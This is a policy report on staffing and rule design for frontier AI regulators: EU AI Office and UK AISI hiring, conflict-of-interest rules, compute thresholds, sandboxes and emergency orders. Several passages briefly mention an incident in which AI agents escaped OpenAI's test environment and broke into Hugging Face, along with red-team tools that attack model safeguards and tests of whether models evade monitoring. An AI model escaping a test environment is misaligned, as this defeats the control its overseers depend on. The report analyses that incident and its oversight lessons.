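The European Commission's platform supervisors ended 2025 with unspent fees after recruiting later than planned. An AI regulator needs specialists who are harder to find than the ones those supervisors need.

### The skills the work needs

After an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face, a regulator needs security specialists to trace how the agents got out of OpenAI's test environment and model evaluators to find out whether the model would do the same under other conditions. It needs lawyers to decide which duty the developer may have broken and what evidence would convince a court, and investigators to secure the logs, question employees and meet the deadlines.

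The technical work alone requires many kinds of specialist. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for applicants issued in July, lists ten types of technology specialist. They include people who can test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft, audit AI systems, or combine knowledge of AI and biological or nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone can do more than two or three of these jobs, so the Commission plans to form a team of scientists, lawyers and policy staff for each case.

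A new regulator can recruit lawyers and investigators from competition, data protection or product safety authorities, but people who have tested frontier models are much harder to find. Most of them work for the companies that build the models, and the rest work for a handful of non-profits, universities and safety institutes.

### Why governments struggle to hire them

Pay is the obvious problem. In September 2025 the AI Office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, while technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed rigid pay scales that leave little room to negotiate with individual candidates.

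Nationality rules further shrink the pool of candidates. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and it is under pressure to balance all 27 nationalities. Baneth doubts that any firm rule requires this balance, but a European Commission (2025) notice for an administrative job in the AI safety unit refers to a list of underrepresented member states. The AI Office's jobs are in Brussels, but Siddhi Pal of interface, a Berlin research institute, told Transformer that many of the few Europeans with the right skills have moved to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris.

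Recruitment is also slow. For the AI Office's next jobs, applicants had to register in an EU database and fill in a separate form by 8 September 2026. When a post becomes vacant, officials invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test, an interview or both. The jobs will open during 2027, if the budget allows, so an applicant could wait more than a year. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said in 2025 that candidates were taking other jobs while they waited. Successful applicants get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. A researcher with a permanent job elsewhere may not want to move to Brussels on those terms.

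Security clearance adds a delay that money can't shorten. In Britain, clearance for secret material usually requires at least two years of recent residence, and the highest level usually requires ten, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. A government may therefore hire a foreign specialist in biological risks who can't read its intelligence on biological weapons until years later.

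### The EU AI Office and AISI compared

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
| Specialists in frontier models | 38 in the AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds | More than 100 technical staff (July 2026) |
| Advertised pay | $55,000–$120,000, with low taxes (2025) | £65,000–£145,000, or about $86,000–$193,000 (September 2026) |
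| Who can apply | EU citizens | Almost all nationalities for technical jobs |
| Legal duty to enforce rules | Yes | No |

The AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. It had about 85 staff in December 2024, according to Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. By September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to add 35 by the end of the year, for a total of 160. Seven months after that deadline it had 145. A Commission official told Soares that 38 of them worked on safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Other counts of the safety unit from that summer are similar. *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (The Next Web, 2026) gives 36, and *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) attributes a figure of "over 40" to the responsible commissioner. If the unit divided its people evenly among the four main risks in the code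 of practice, each risk would get nine or ten people to cover every developer.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts to enforce the AI Act, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The roughly 40 contract jobs it advertised in July are presumably the same ones. If all 38 went to the two units, they would have 110 people between them, some of whom would work on parts of the AI Act other than general-purpose models. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise those models by 2030, as Christoph reports, and Voss wants 200. Both numbers are partly guesses, because no regulator has done this work long enough to know how many people it takes. The EU found people faster for its platform law, the Digital Services Act. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the Digital Services Act Enforcement Team* (2025) sought about 60 in a single call.

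#### What AISI did differently

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff more than the civil service pay scale allows by adding a "technical allowance" to a normal civil service salary. Its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, offers a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the top level. The government's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary, so it contributes about £21,600 a year instead of the £42,000 it would contribute if the allowance also counted.

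Pay probably explains less of AISI's success than these figures suggest. A British employee on £145,000 keeps about £89,000 ($118,000) after income tax and national insurance. That is close to the top of the AI Office's pre-tax range, and the Office's staff pay low taxes. The difference in nationality rules seems to matter more. AISI can hire almost anyone for a technical job and sponsor their visa, and it decides what clearance each job needs. For example, a new recruit to the team that attacks models' safeguards needs only a basic check to start, although AISI strongly prefers people eligible for a higher one.

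AISI's founders also kept it clear of much of the government's usual bureaucracy. Its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, compared it to "great startups within government". Technical applicants go through one or two skills tests and two to four interviews. Once hired, they can test models before release, publish research and brief officials who work with the prime minister. For some people, such work matters more than money. *‘We need more time’* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported that Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, had turned down Anthropic and OpenAI to join METR, the non-profit evaluator, because he thought the stakes were so high. This is only one case, and METR is not a government body, but a regulator could appeal to the same motive.

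AISI's leadership also helped it attract and keep staff. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind to become its chief scientist, and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led a team at OpenAI. Researchers who accept lower pay will probably at least want a manager who understands their work.

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Office. AISI has no law to enforce, so it can put most of its effort into recruiting researchers. It also started with more than twice as much money and is based in London, where many AI researchers already live.

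#### Later figures for AISI

AISI has recently found it harder to grow. It had about 90 technical staff in August 2025 and "over a 100" by July 2026, according to DSIT (2026), the department it then belonged to. Its highest salary package has been £145,000 since at least 2025, when that figure appeared in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*. The base salary has risen and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so the best-paid specialists have had a pay cut after inflation.

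Some senior people have also left or changed roles. By November AISI's careers page described Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. In September Leung took on two more roles, as vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's job board had eight listings in October, and several, including one for a research director, only invited people to express interest. AISI will now have to recruit quickly, because the government promised it another £120 million that month, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

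### Five ways to get experts, and what each costs

#### Special pay bands

An allowance like AISI's is cheap compared with the rest of the budget. If 100 technical staff received £45,000 each on average, the total would be £4.5 million a year, or 7.5% of the £60 million AISI expected to have. But the allowance can cause resentment, since a lawyer who works on the same case gets only the base salary. Governments also cannot outbid top companies. Pay of $250,000 would be about 30% more than AISI's best package, but no more than a quarter of what a top company might offer. Pay should be high enough that people can afford to choose the public job, and any further money is probably better spent on computing and support staff.

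#### Fixed tours of duty

People who wouldn't become civil servants for life may agree to serve for two or three years, and they bring recent technical knowledge. But the regulator then has to recruit constantly. A unit of 38 people on three-year tours has to replace about 13 of them every year, and if each replacement takes six months, about six posts are empty at any time. Staff on short contracts also start looking for their next job early, often at the companies they supervise. Tours of perhaps five years would reduce both problems.

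#### Secondments

A company can lend the regulator an employee who knows how a modern developer works. But the employee expects to go back, and may see rival companies' secrets while there. Secondees from industry should therefore train officials and build testing tools, but not work on cases. Borrowing from other public bodies is safer. The European Commission (2024) asked member states for 20 experts for the AI Office, including six technology specialists, for one year, extendable to four. This mostly moves the shortage from one public body to another, since national authorities such as Poland's, which had six people in October, need the same experts.

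#### Shared expert pools

The AI Act gives the AI Office and the national authorities a shared scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when the AI Office's powers took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Sharing experts gives a small authority access to specialists it could not employ full-time. But the experts have other jobs, and after a serious incident every authority would want their help at the same time.

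#### Contractors

A regulator can also hire an outside laboratory to run tests, which is the quickest way to start. But few firms can test frontier models, some of those also work for the developers, and contractors take their experience with them when the contract ends. The regulator also needs its own staff who can specify the test and notice a bad result, or it will end up like the aviation officials who did not understand Boeing's software.

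Whatever staffing mix a designer chooses, the permanent staff should at least be able to design a test, run it and defend the result in court. A frontier AI regulator probably needs a few dozen permanent evaluators and security specialists to do this. Outsiders can add capacity and rare knowledge.

### Movement between regulator and industry

Most of these options bring in people from AI companies or send people to them. Simon Möller worked at Google before he joined the AI Office's safety unit. Wout Schellaert evaluated models for OpenAI as a consultant in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left, according to *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a summary of a Politico report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. People with this experience know which internal tests a developer is likely to have run, and so which documents to ask for. They may also be reluctant to embarrass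 old colleagues or a possible next employer.

Research on other regulators finds that the prospect of a private-sector job can make staff stricter or more lenient. In 2015 Ed deHaan and three colleagues published a study of more than 300 lawyers who had worked on fraud cases at the SEC, the American securities regulator. Overall, the prospect of a private career seemed to make the lawyers enforce the law more aggressively, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill, but there were some signs of leniency in the kinds of case where favours were more likely. In 2018 Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and this leniency seems to have lowered the quality of the patents.

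One plausible explanation is that a trial lawyer builds a reputation by winning in public, while nobody notices when an examiner approves a weak application. Much of a model evaluator's work is like the examiner's, because outsiders never see the extra test the evaluator decided not to run. AI also has very few large employers, so almost any case may concern a company the evaluator would like to join.

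Three kinds of rule limit the harm:

- **Recusal** keeps officials away from cases about a former employer, or about a company with which they are discussing a job. In a small unit this can be expensive. If four of ten evaluators came from the same developer, only six could work on its models.
- **Waiting periods** delay a move to a regulated company. EU staff must report any new job in the two years after they leave, and their institution can forbid one that conflicts with their recent work. A long ban will put off good applicants unless the regulator pays for it, and six months' pay for AISI's best-paid specialists would cost £72,500 each.
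- **Bans on holding shares** stop officials from profiting from their own decisions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a list of companies in which many of its staff may not invest. The difficulty in AI is that companies pay staff partly in shares, which employees of a private company can often sell only when the company lets them. A recruit who can't sell should be kept off any case that would affect the price.

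Clear rules also protect recruits. The White House removed Collin Burns from the American testing centre. With a published recusal rule, it could have kept him off cases about Anthropic, his former employer, and let him run everything else.

Outsiders need a way to check that the conflict-of-interest rules work. The Commission does not normally name its junior officials, which is reasonable, but it could publish each year how many people joined the AI Office from developers, how many left to work for developers, and how often staff stood aside from a case.

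### How much of the work can AI agents do?

AI agents can take over much of the testing. AISI's red team already builds tools that use one language model to attack another's safeguards, so a few engineers can make far more attempts than they could by hand. Two British pilot projects using frontier AI have helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government computer systems, according to a British government announcement that the Emirates News Agency reported in October 2026.

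Agents can also do some of the staff's reading. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, analysed more than 1,300 transcripts of AI agents after the Hugging Face break-in. One person spending an hour on each would need about eight months. An agent could do a first reading in about a day and pass the strangest passages to a human. It could also compare each new version of a company's safety framework with the last and flag every promise that had become weaker.

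Ordinary office tools save much less. DSIT reports that 57% of its staff save at least an hour a week with AI, compared with 27% across the civil service, but an hour is less than 3% of a working week. The French government inspectorates IGAS, IGF and IGA found something similar in *AI and the public administration* (2026). They consider specialised tools, such as those for detecting fraud, the most promising, provided that departments develop them with the staff who will use them. They also found that departments were building the same general tools separately. AI regulators could avoid this duplication by sharing their testing software, as AISI does with its open-source platform, Inspect.

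The Commission may be slow to adopt such tools. In October 2026, a group of outside advisers urged it to appoint AI officers by mid-2027 and to test AI in two or three volunteer departments by the end of that year, according to EconoTimes' *EU Advisers Urge Commission to Build AI Roles and Sandboxes* (2026). The AI Office should not wait that long.

#### Depending on the companies' products

The best AI agents come from the companies that a regulator supervises, which creates several risks. A regulator that used OpenAI's model to review Anthropic's confidential report would be giving the report to a competitor, unless the model ran on computers that OpenAI could not access. The supplier could also learn from the regulator's questions what it was investigating. A model might be less likely to detect faults that it shares, or might rate its own developer's systems too highly. Finally, the regulator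 could lose access to a model through no fault of its own. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June, a European regulator that relied on them would have lost its tools.

A regulator can reduce these risks if it never relies only on a developer's model to check that developer's work. It can keep an open-weight model on its own computers as a backup, even if that model is somewhat weaker. It should also measure how often its agents miss faults. Staff could hide 20 known faults in a set of documents, and if the agent found only 12, they would know that it misses about 40% of such faults.

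Even with AI agents, people have to decide what is worth testing, interview a developer's engineers and explain to a judge why the regulator ordered a model off the market. Agents therefore reduce the number of people a regulator needs for routine work more than they reduce the skill its staff need. A regulator that hired only junior staff because it had good agents would have nobody who could tell when the agents were wrong.

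### Signs that a regulator lacks the right people

Long vacancies are the easiest sign of hiring trouble to see. The AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and the office's director filled in. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Commission did not announce the appointment of the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate until August 2026. Developers released several generations of models in the meantime. A regulator should publish how long each technical post has been empty and treat any vacancy over six months as a problem for its leadership.

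A generalist in charge of a technical unit is a more ambiguous sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that Matthieu Delescluse had been appointed head of the safety unit. He has spent about two decades on digital policy, including telecoms and roaming charges, and has a doctorate in neuroscience but no particular experience of AI safety. His knowledge of the Commission may well help the unit get its cases through, and Abate can advise on the science. But a manager who can't judge a test result may hesitate to act on it when the developer's experts dispute it. It would be worth checking who in the unit can order further tests and whether that person understands the earlier ones.

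A regulator should also be able to name the evidence behind its findings. If its reports cite only what companies submitted, it is either not running its own tests or not trusting them, and the companies are in effect assessing themselves. As the regulator hires more staff, a larger share of its findings should rest on its own work. If that share stays flat, the new staff are probably spending their time on correspondence instead.

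At least two AI Office employees moved to AISI in 2025, which suggests that a regulator can lose staff to another government as well as to industry. Exit interviews would show whether they left because of the pay, the contracts or the work, and only pay is expensive to fix.

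## Writing rules that can change as AI changes

Even a regulator with expert staff has no power over a dangerous model that its rules don't cover. The rules therefore need to change as models do, but companies also need to know what the law will require of a product they are still building. Lawmakers usually handle this by spreading the rules over several kinds of document, so that the parts most likely to go out of date are the easiest to change.

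### Five layers of rules

The AI Act has all five of the usual layers, so the table uses the EU's experience.

| Layer | Who can change it | How long a change takes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Parliament and the member states | More than three years for the original Act | Binding |
| Delegated rules | The European Commission, within limits set by the statute | Months, including at least three in which Parliament or the member states can object | Binding, unless a court finds that the Commission exceeded its limits |
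| Code of practice | Experts draft it and the Commission approves it | About nine months for the first version | Voluntary, but signing helps a company show that it complies |
| Technical standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | More than three years so far for high-risk systems | Voluntary, but the law presumes that a company meeting an approved standard complies |
| Guidance | The regulator alone | Weeks or months | Does not bind courts |

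Each layer of rules can add detail to the same duty. To address loss of control, for example, the statute would require developers to keep their models under human control, and a delegated rule would specify which models the duty covers. The code would describe how to assess the risk. A standard would set how many times testers must repeat a test, and guidance would explain what counts as a repeat.

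A designer can decide where a rule belongs by asking how soon it will be out of date and how much damage a bad change could do. The right number of test runs may change within a year, and a mistake is easy to correct. The power to take a model off the market hardly goes out of date, and misusing it could ruin a company, so the statute should contain both the power and its limits. The hardest rules to place are those that go out of date quickly and have large consequences. The clearest example is the compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of calculations used to train a model.

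### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26

The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 calculations. The FRONTIER Act, California's frontier AI law (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act all set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will need before training starts, so the developer's duties can begin before the model exists. Compute is also expensive, which keeps most small companies and universities below the threshold.

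On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 calculations to train. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes the further training that follows the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, where another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26. Anthropic had already told the writer Ethan Mollick, whom the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model. California adopted its 10^26 threshold about six months after that statement.

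Suppose a developer releases three models in a year, trained with 3×10^25, 8×10^25 and 2×10^26 calculations. EU law presumes that all three pose systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the third would require the developer to publish a transparency report and tell the government about a loss of control. Even if the second model turned out to be the most capable of hacking, the Act's emergency powers would not apply to it.

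The gap will probably widen, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that put the improvement at roughly three to four times a year. At three times a year, a developer two years from now could match a model trained today with 10^26 calculations by using about 10^25.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks reliance on the higher compute threshold left a serious case, the Hugging Face break-in, outside regulation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California did conclude that the break-in fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. But compute may not have been the reason. SB 53 also counts a loss of control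 as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, as *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (National Law Review, 2026) explains, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

OpenAI's response fits the second explanation better. The company asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That would widen the definition of an incident without changing the compute threshold. If the definition was the problem, a lower threshold would not have caught the case.

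#### Whether the line should rise or fall

People who disagree about where to set the threshold often want it for different purposes. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models should rise as developers spend more on training, while one meant to catch every model that can do serious harm should fall, because such models get cheaper to build every year.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, takes the first view. Anthropic has proposed a line of 10^25 for large developers since June, and its draft bill uses the same number. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Sacks asked whether 10^25 was still the frontier and warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A falling line would reach smaller companies each year.

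Anthropic's position also calls for some caution, since a large company can afford duties that would strain a smaller rival. McCandlish replies that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than others. Outsiders cannot check this because developers keep their training figures secret. Kaplan's disclosure showed that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's figures. A regulator that uses a compute threshold therefore needs the power to demand these figures.

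The FRONTIER Act concerns catastrophic risk, so its threshold should be able to fall. One good argument for letting it rise is that a hacking ability that is dangerous today may be much less so in two years, once defenders have used similar models to fix their software. This argument applies to cyberattacks but hardly to biological weapons, where defences take far longer to build.

### Capability, revenue and designation

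Compute is a proxy for what a model can do, which is what lawmakers care about. Each of the main alternatives misses something different.

| Trigger | When the regulator knows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Before training | Efficient models, and small models trained on a larger model's output |
| Capability tests | After training, and only if the tests are good | Abilities that the testers fail to bring out |
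| Revenue or spending | After the accounts close | Dangerous models from small or unprofitable developers |
| Case-by-case designation | After officials notice the model | Models that nobody has examined |

Capability tests come closest to the real concern, but the choice of measure matters. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objected that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

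A legal limit on pretraining loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, even though it was the weaker model, scoring 137 on the same index against 149 for o3. The limit would also have pushed developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could make models harder to align with what people want. Anthropic's alternative is to test finished models, test whether they can evade monitoring, measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, and place outside evaluators inside the companies. That is a better basis for deciding what safeguards a model needs, but a poor first filter, because someone has to build and test the model before the rules apply.

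Revenue is easy to check and hard to fake, and a revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of complying. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "large" only if it meets both a spending threshold and a $50 million revenue threshold. A start-up that had raised $3 billion, spent it on training and sold nothing would not count as large, but it would if meeting either threshold were enough.

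Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, and it considers factors such as benchmark results and the number of business users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. These procedures can correct mistakes in both directions, but each decision takes staff time and may end in court.

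A workable combination would start with a fairly low compute threshold, perhaps 10^25 operations, that requires only a notice to the regulator and a standard set of tests. The test results would decide which models face heavier duties. A revenue or spending floor could excuse small developers from most of the paperwork, and the regulator could designate dangerous models that the thresholds missed. The exact compute threshold would then matter less, because crossing it would add few duties.

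### Who should be able to move the line

The three systems differ in who can change the compute line. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower it through a delegated rule. In California, only the legislature can change it, although a state department must recommend updates each year from 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary of commerce for AI security can raise it but not lower it.

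This last arrangement contradicts itself. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the under secretary to choose the threshold that best covers the models posing catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but the under secretary may only raise it, and must consider doing so at least every two years. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years the threshold would let through models about nine times as effective for the same computing.

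The restriction does answer one fear about the bill. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the newsletter writer thezvi mentions an early critic who worried that the regulator could move the thresholds against open models. An official who can only raise the thresholds could free more developers from the rules but never bring more in. Congress could give similar protection and still allow adjustments in both directions by letting the under secretary set the threshold anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27 and requiring a new law for anything outside that range.

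Writing such a power into the statute is especially important in the United States. For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. The Court said Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by authorising it to define a term. Judges then check whether the agency stayed within that authority and gave good reasons.

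Suppose a law imposed duties on "advanced AI models" and left the agency to work out which ones. A developer could sue and persuade a judge to adopt its own definition, and the agency's expertise would count only as far as the judge found it convincing. If the law instead authorised the agency to define the term by regulation, using listed criteria, the dispute would be about whether the agency had followed those criteria. The FRONTIER Act does this fairly well. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls the under secretary's rule-making power "narrow", and the bill lists the rules one by one. With such a narrow list, however, a court would probably reject any rule on a danger that Congress did not foresee.

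### Review dates and expiry clauses

A review date requires officials to reconsider a rule, while an expiry clause ends the rule unless somebody renews it. Reviews are safer, but officials can do them without much thought. The FRONTIER Act improves on a simple review requirement by making the under secretary publish each decision on the thresholds and the reasons for it, so outsiders can at least spot careless decisions.

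Expiry clauses put pressure on lawmakers to act, but a law can lapse when they are busy with something else. The Cybersecurity Act of 2015 protected American companies that shared information about cyberattacks. Few lawmakers opposed it, but it expired at the end of September 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress took about six weeks to revive it. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 would renew it again.

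Expiry therefore suits powers that would be dangerous if they became permanent, such as emergency orders. For basic safety duties, a review with a default is better. For example, if the regulator had not reviewed the compute line by the deadline, the line could automatically fall by half. Companies, and anyone who thought the lower line was wrong, would then have a reason to press for the review.

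Some laws are openly provisional. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks locking in bad rules and waiting leaves people exposed. They see SB 53 as a way out because it makes developers disclose how they manage risks, which gives officials evidence for stronger rules later. This works only if someone is responsible for turning the disclosures into proposals. In the break-in case, the first request for a change came after the harm, and the reports required by the law do not seem to have prompted it.

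### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a product under a regulator's supervision, usually with some protection from penalties. The AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox. The company and the regulator agree on a plan, and at the end the regulator writes a report that the company can use as evidence of compliance. A company that follows the plan in good faith doesn't face fines under the Act for breaches during the trial.

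Sandboxes should also help regulators learn where their rules are unclear. In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) describe an intended process that begins when companies run into problems adapting their practices to the law. Authorities collect these problems from many companies, and the Commission uses them to revise the rules. The collecting stage matters most because one company's difficulty is rarely enough to change the rules.

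In theory, regulators can learn from sandboxes, but there is much better evidence on what companies gain. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms entering the British financial regulator's sandbox raised about 15% more capital afterwards. That suggests investors valued the regulator's attention, but it doesn't show that the regulator wrote better rules. Utah's experience is more encouraging. Its AI office studied mental health chatbots with companies and researchers, and in 2025 the state passed a law on them that drew on this work. This is limited evidence, though, because it comes from a single small state office.

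Regulators can probably learn less from sandboxes about frontier models than about tools such as recruitment software. Participation is voluntary, and companies with the most to hide are the least likely to take part. A trial can also test a recruitment tool on a few hundred real applicants, but no one would test on the public whether a model helps people make biological weapons. To check whether its sandbox is working, a regulator could list in each trial's final report the rules that caused confusion, then say publicly within three months whether it will change them. If 30 trials led to no changes, the sandbox would be helping companies but doing little to improve the rules.

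### Emergency orders

Ordinary changes take months, so a regulator also needs a way to stop something immediately. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are the most detailed American proposal. An order could cover all of a model's development, release or internal use, or only certain users, purposes or means of access. The commerce secretary would act in two stages, and the table shows the latest possible date for each step.

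| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Congress receives a copy |
| 10 | The developer's last chance to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | The secretary must decide the case after the hearing |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | The final order lapses unless the secretary renews it on fresh findings |

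#### Trigger

The secretary must conclude that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or huge damage. The risk therefore has to be present or impending, but the disaster does not have to be close. A model that might help somebody build a weapon in five years could arguably qualify today. The drafters could fix this by requiring that serious harm be likely to occur before the ordinary procedures could prevent it.

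#### Evidence

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and also a technical assessment if the secretary has published relevant methods. A secretary who never published methods would never have to carry out an assessment, so the bill should require publication.

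At the hearing, the secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports it. But the secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, also decides the case. The secretary must consult the under secretary for AI security but can ignore the advice. Since the president can dismiss the secretary, a political decision could pass every step of this procedure.

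#### Time limit and court review

The expiry dates are the best part of the design because they prevent the secretary from keeping a model off the market by doing nothing. The secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and must lift an order once the developer has met the conditions in it.

Except on constitutional claims, courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, which may take 45 days. A developer with $50 billion in yearly sales makes about $6 billion of them in that time. The public may not know the reason for any lost sales, because the secretary has to publish only final orders. The argument for the delay is that a judge with no technical staff could mistakenly allow the release of a dangerous model. As a compromise, a court could hear the case after about ten days while the order stayed in force. Once an order is final, one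 federal court in Washington handles the case quickly, and suing does not suspend the order.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done with Anthropic's models in June. But this limit would apply only to models above 10^26. Officials could not issue an emergency order for the many Claude models below that threshold, and they could still improvise with other laws. They could also try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as keeping technology from foreigners.

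### What flexibility costs

Companies have some reason to complain that flexible rules are hard to plan for. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues cite surveys linking uncertainty about AI rules to hesitant investment and uneven preparation. But they defend limited uncertainty, because rules that become precise too early leave no room to discover what works. Companies can cope with change more easily if they know when it can happen. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations. Limiting changes to a fixed date each year, except in emergencies, would also help.

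Flexible rules also give lobbyists more chances to influence them. A company that loses the argument in parliament can try again when officials write the delegated rules, and again when experts draft the code. Large developers can afford to attend every meeting. While experts were drafting the EU's code in 2025, campaigners complained that developers had separate workshops with the people in charge. A regulator can reduce large developers' advantage by publishing every proposed change to a draft with the name of whoever proposed it, and by paying the costs of participants who have no commercial interest.

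Officials can change guidance on their own. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines that count the computing used to make artificial training data towards its 10^25 threshold. This was sensible, since developers could otherwise move work out of the main training run, but it widened the law's reach without a vote. The FRONTIER Act's definition doesn't clearly cover such computing, though its emergency orders extend to new models trained largely on a restricted model's output. When guidance changes which companies have duties, the regulator should at least consult on it first, or put the change in a delegated rule that parliament can reject.

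### The EU's postponement

When part of its system for regulating AI was late, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, such as tools that screen job applicants or decide on loans, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also gave AI inside regulated products another year. The amendment went from proposal to law in less than nine months, much less time than it took to write any rule in the Act.

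Supporters can fairly call this adaptation. The Act relies on technical standards to explain what its general duties mean, and the standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out that the Commission has still not adopted the standards. Without this change, companies would have had to guess what the duties required, and many countries had no authority ready to correct them. The duties remain and now have fixed start dates.

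Opponents see the delay as a retreat under pressure. The heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and more than a hundred civil society groups objected to the Commission's plan that autumn. Companies also help to write the standards whose lateness was used to justify the delay. Until the duties begin, people whom these systems turn down for a job or a loan go without the Act's protection. Some will go without it for longer, and each month of delay adds to their number, because the duties generally do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless a system's design later changes significantly.

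The missing standards justified some change, but not postponing everything. A company does not need a European standard to keep records, report failures to the regulator or name a person who can overrule the system. Those duties could have started on time, with fines limited at first to companies that made no serious attempt to comply. The Commission could also have written its own specifications, which the Act allows when standards are late. On this evidence, the postponement was partly a retreat, because it covered more than the missing standards required. If the standards are still unfinished in autumn 2027, the Commission will face the same choice, and a second postponement would be much harder to defend.

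## Getting information and access from AI developers

A regulator can apply its rules only to what it knows about. It can get information from developers by agreement, by legal demand, or by having evaluators work inside the company. A company can withhold something under each method, so it makes sense to compare them by what the company can refuse and the consequences of refusing.

### What a regulator needs to see

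A regulator needs to see new models before release, while there is still time to change them. Testers learn more if they also get earlier versions and a version without safeguards. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates. According to OpenAI, AISI has also tested the company's models without the filters that normally block hacking requests, to measure the models' underlying ability.

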